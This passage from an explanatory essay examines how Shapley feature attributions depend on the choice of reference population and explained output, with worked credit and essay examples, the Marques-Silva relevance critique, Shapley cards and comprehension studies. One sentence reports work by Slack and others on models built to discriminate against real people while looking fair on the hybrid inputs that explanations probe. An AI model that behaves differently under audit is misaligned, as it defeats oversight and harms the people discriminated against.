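Watson cites evidence that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight, while a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. Each man's explanation therefore points towards the diet he already preferred. That may be helpful if both diets work, since people are more likely to keep to a diet they like. But diet isn't a feature of the model, and the two men's tastes affected only which people they were compared with. The attributions are not evidence that either diet would work for either man.

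### Which purpose suits each reference?

A matched reference suits a patient or doctor who wants to know what is unusual for someone of the patient's age and sex. It also suits advice if nobody can change the matched features. An auditor can use one as long as the trait under investigation still varies within the reference.

A neutral reference at the cutoff suits an organisation that has to explain many yes-or-no decisions by the same standard. If the model predicts a quantity with no cutoff, such as the number of bicycle rentals, real cases with near-average predictions are a reasonable choice when there are plenty of them. A single constructed point is harder to justify unless the organisation can show that real cases resemble it.

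Watson's method is best for one person with a definite decision to make and a few realistic options. It is a poor choice for a report that opposing sides have to trust, such as evidence in a lawsuit, because the result depends on one side's interests.

These recommendations come from matching the reference to the question, and there is little evidence that a better-matched reference leads to better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a model's score and one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, or with no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. One of the eight used only background cases with particular model outputs, much as a neutral reference does. The study didn't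 test references matched on age or sex, or ones chosen to fit the reviewer's aims.

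## What can the choice of reference not settle?

Even if a lender compares a rejected applicant with exactly the right people, it still has to decide which of the model's outputs to explain. The program will still score hybrid inputs that may make no sense, and the applicant may still read the result as a forecast of what would happen if they changed something. Some critics also think Shapley attributions can miss the features that matter, whatever the reference.

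### Which output?

A credit model typically produces log-odds, converts them to a probability, and turns the probability into a decision. Kumar and Chandran measured how often an attribution's sign changes depending on which of these three outputs is explained. They simulated a million cases with two independent features and a model that accepts anyone with a probability of at least 50%. The first column below gives the standard deviation of each feature's effect on the log-odds, and the other columns give the share of cases in which the sign differed between two outputs.

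| Spread of the two effects | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

When applicants are very similar, the two outputs agree because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is almost straight over a short range. When applicants are extremely varied, nearly all of them have a probability close to 0 or 1, so the probability behaves like the decision. In the middle row, the most important feature also differed between log-odds and the decision in 6.95% of cases.

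One of their examples shows how the ranking can change. Two features each add 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds, compared with an average of zero, and the bank approves anyone at zero or above. On the log-odds scale, each feature gets 0.1. When the output is the decision, the attributions differ because the first feature varies a lot between applicants and the second hardly varies. Someone who knows only the first value can be almost sure the applicant will be approved, because the second will rarely take away as much as 0.1. Someone who knows only the second value has learned very little about the decision. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, which fit their description, the formula gives the first feature 0.48 and the second 0.02.

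Even with the same reference population, the attributions can have a negative total on one scale and a positive total on another. One bank in the previous section had an average risk of 26% by probability but 12.5% by log-odds. An applicant with a risk of 20% is below the first average and above the second, so the total is negative on the probability scale and positive on the log-odds scale.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the organisation uses, which is the decision when it accepts or rejects loans and the probability when it estimates defaults. This is sensible, but explaining the decision hides how far an applicant was from the cutoff. If every reference case was approved, a rejected applicant's attributions always add up to −1, whether the applicant missed the cutoff by one point or a hundred. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cutoff can also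 get very different attributions. Both problems, like the CFPB's methods, give a lender a reason to explain the score instead.

Pliatsika distinguishes comparing with A− students from explaining the event "received an A−". The difference is easiest to see by changing the reference group and the outcome being explained one at a time. The essay from earlier is rated 8 for argument and 9 for sources, and its score is 6 times the argument rating plus 4 times the sources rating. Suppose an A− requires 90 to 94 points.

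| Baseline essay | Explained output | Argument | Sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average essay (6, 7) | Score | +12 | +8 | +20 |
| Average essay (6, 7) | Received an A− (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical A− essay (9.5, 8.5) | Score | −9 | +2 | −7 |
| Typical A− essay (9.5, 8.5) | Received an A− (1 or 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Changing only the output gives a row of zeros, because neither essay got an A− and neither hybrid would have. Changing only the baseline gives the student a useful answer in points, including a small credit for sources. Changing both removes that credit, because the A− essay would have kept its grade with this student's sources. A teacher could reasonably use either the third or the fourth row to answer "Why not an A−?"

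### Impossible inputs and real changes

A well-chosen population doesn't make the hybrid inputs realistic. Kumar and colleagues point to models in which one feature is calculated from others. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts and the ratio of debts to income. The rejected applicant earns $60,000 and owes $30,000, a ratio of 50%, and the reference is a similar approved applicant with a ratio of 25%. One hybrid earns $60,000, owes $30,000 and has a ratio of 25%, which is impossible. The training data contains no such applicants, but the model's output for this one still affects the attributions. Revealing the three columns together would prevent this hybrid. Model builders can also exploit the weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but not on the hybrids, so that the explanation looks fair.

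Even when every hybrid is plausible, an attribution describes how the model responds to substituted values, not what would happen if a person changed a feature. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing one input while leaving the others alone is only one of the many steps that a Shapley value averages. In the small model from the opening section, f = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, the attribution of x₁ was 2.5, but setting x₁ back to 0 in the explained input would lower the output by 3.

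The rest of the gap depends on facts about the world outside the model. Suppose a credit score gives one point for every $1,000 of income and three points for every year in the current job. An applicant with four years in a job leaves it for one that pays $10,000 more. The higher income adds 10 points, but the lost tenure subtracts 12, so the score falls. No attribution for income would have shown this, because the calculation changes income without changing anything else. Even a higher score would only be a prediction. Whether the new job makes the applicant more likely to repay can't be determined from how the model responds to a different income.

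Some researchers hope that a complete causal model of the data would identify a single correct Shapley value. Pliatsika accepts that causal knowledge helps with the rule for filling in absent features, but replies that someone would still have to choose the reference population and the output. This seems right, because a bank could know exactly how a pay rise affects debts and still not know whether an applicant wants to be compared with everyone or with the people who got a loan.

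### Does a large attribution mean a feature is relevant?

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) make a more basic objection in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. They argue that Shapley attributions, as usually calculated, can give all the credit to an irrelevant feature and none to the one that matters.

One definition of relevance uses sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the explained input's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it.

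One of their examples has two yes-or-no features and a number in it that can vary. With that number set to ½, the outputs are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is (1, 1). Once x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ isn't. The reference population is the four inputs, counted equally, with an average output of 0.5. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0. Adding x₂, the irrelevant feature, raises the expected output by 1 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so x₂ gets the average, 0.5.

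Would a different reference answer the objection? Calculating the attributions against each case separately helps to see:

| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1 | +2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The zero for x₁ is the average of +1 and −1, the same kind of cancellation that hid the hour of day in the bicycle model. An analyst who looked at the separate comparisons would see that x₁ matters. But x₂ gets zero only if the reference population contains no (0, 0) cases, and an analyst would have no reason to leave them out without already knowing that x₂ was irrelevant. A different reference therefore resolves half of this example and isn't a general solution. Marques-Silva and his co-authors also consider single baselines inadequate.

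The credit for x₂ is calculated correctly. While x₁ is still 0, changing x₂ moves the output from −2 to 2, and half the orders include that step. But with (0, 0) as the reference, x₂ gets twice as much credit as x₁, even though changing x₁ alone covers the whole gap. I find that hard to defend as an account of which feature mattered. The objection is strong against anyone who treats a ranking of attributions as a list of what the prediction depended on, but weaker against someone who only wants to divide up a difference, since the formula does that correctly.

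Their proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the model's average output with a simple test:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from measures of voting power, where a voter matters if their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, x₁ should get 1 and x₂ should get 0, and they do. Irrelevant features always get zero.

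The repair also removes the comparison, because its scores explain what guarantees a prediction rather than why it differs from somebody else's. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show an applicant which features helped and which hurt, or by how much.

The practical version again requires a choice of cases, because checking every possible input takes too long and the program, nuSHAP, checks a sample instead. A set of features passes if every sampled case that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. As with Conditional Shapley, if every value in the sample is unique, all the features get equal credit unless the user accepts near matches.

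Marques-Silva and his co-authors compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of irises, 0.37 on one about adults' incomes, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The low figures show that the two methods often disagree, so nobody should use one as a substitute for the other. Marques-Silva and his co-authors take them as evidence that SHAP is misleading, but they show that SHAP is wrong only if we already accept that relevance means sufficiency.

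### What should accompany an attribution

Pliatsika's Shapley card has eight fields and is based on the documentation sheets that some developers publish with their models. The table shows a completed card for the rejected applicant with the invented credit score, using people who only just passed as the reference group. The group's size and date are also invented.

| Field | What it records | Entry for this denial |
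|---|---|---|
| Intended context | Why someone produced the explanation | To give the applicant the main reasons for the denial. It isn't advice. |
| Explicand | Whom it is about | One applicant: income $60,000, utilisation 50%, account age four years |
| Model | How the lender gets its predictions | Score = income in thousands − utilisation + 5 × account age |
| Target | The explained output and its scale | The score, in points. The applicant has 30 and needed 50. |
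| Reference | Whom the applicant is compared with | All 400 applicants from last year who scored 50 or slightly more. Averages: $63,000, 43%, six years |
| Attributes | Which features share the credit | Income, utilisation and account age, each on its own |
| Assumptions | How the program builds hybrid inputs | Marginal Shapley: one reference case at a time supplies all the absent values |
| Other | Approximations and their error | None. The calculation is exact and uses all 400 cases. |

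This card makes clear what the attributions of −3 for income, −7 for utilisation and −10 for account age mean. Without the Reference entry, a reader might assume a comparison with all applicants, where income and utilisation both get +10. Without the Target entry, they might mistake the −10 for ten percentage points.

The entries need more detail than those in Pliatsika's examples. One example card describes the reference as "Population" and the assumption as "Independence". "Independence" could mean the marginal rule or a separate draw for each absent feature, and these can produce different totals. The card also has no field for the reference prediction, which is 50 here, or for how much the one-to-one attributions vary. A lender should add both fields. Each would take one line.

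Pliatsika considers the objection that a single standard method would be better, because eight fields burden readers and make models harder to compare. The reply is that a standard method also fixes the question being answered, which may not be the reader's question. As a reasonable compromise, a lender with thousands of similar denials could use one configuration for all of them and publish one card, which treats applicants consistently and still lets critics see the choice. But disclosing a choice doesn't make it a good one. A company could pick a convenient population and still fill in every field honestly, and Pliatsika calls for research into which combinations are open to manipulation.

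### Do readers notice the reference?

A card helps only if people understand it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. No published experiment seems to have changed the reference population behind a Shapley explanation and tested whether readers notice.

The closest study is *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), which showed explanations of a cancer-risk model to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the patient's sex, with no symptoms. Each Shapley chart printed the baseline's values in grey next to the patient's, and the text above it said that the features explained the difference between the two risks. On the next page, participants chose the best of four descriptions of a feature's percentage. The odds of choosing correctly were 0.46 for the public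 and 0.32 for the students, or probabilities of about 32% and 24%, compared with 25% for guessing.

That is a poor result for a baseline stated so plainly, but the question also tested whether participants understood the averaging. One of the wrong answers mentioned the baseline too, but described a change to one feature at a time instead of an average over combinations. Someone who chose it had noticed the comparison but misunderstood the averaging. Rago and colleagues also accept that the task may have been too hard. Participants from the public rated their understanding of the Shapley charts at 5.6 out of 10, and the students rated theirs at 6.2.

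In other studies, participants see the reference prediction but aren't asked about it. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people on explanations of house prices. Some saw plain bar charts, and others saw waterfall plots, which stack the bars end to end from the reference prediction (the average) to the one being explained (*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, 2026). The nine questions covered which features were important, whether they raised or lowered the price, and how they combined, but not what the reference prediction meant. People did about equally well with both charts, so showing the reference prediction didn't help them with those questions.

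In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) gave 80 non-experts an explanation of a car insurance price, with attributions relative to the average prediction. They asked 22 questions about which information the model used, what effect it had and whether it would have the same effect for someone else. People who also got background on the model and on insurance averaged 15.9 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for those who got only the attributions. Across all versions of the interface, background information made people significantly more satisfied, but its effect on understanding fell just short of statistical significance.

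A study of another method suggests that an explanation's starting point is easy to overlook. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested explanations that start with how common each outcome is and then add the evidence from each feature. Most participants ignored the starting probabilities or used them incorrectly, even after a tutorial that spent about a third of its time on them.

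People may also not realise what they have missed. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people about four kinds of explanation. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand, but also among the most likely to lead people to overconfident conclusions that it didn't support. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied 147 non-technical users of a SHAP-based interface, whose sense of understanding declined once the researchers examined it. Expertise may not protect people much. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

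Some evidence supports choosing a comparison that readers already have in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 628 people, in which some explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Those explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. They weren't Shapley attributions, though, and they used a predicted human choice as the comparison, not a population of cases.
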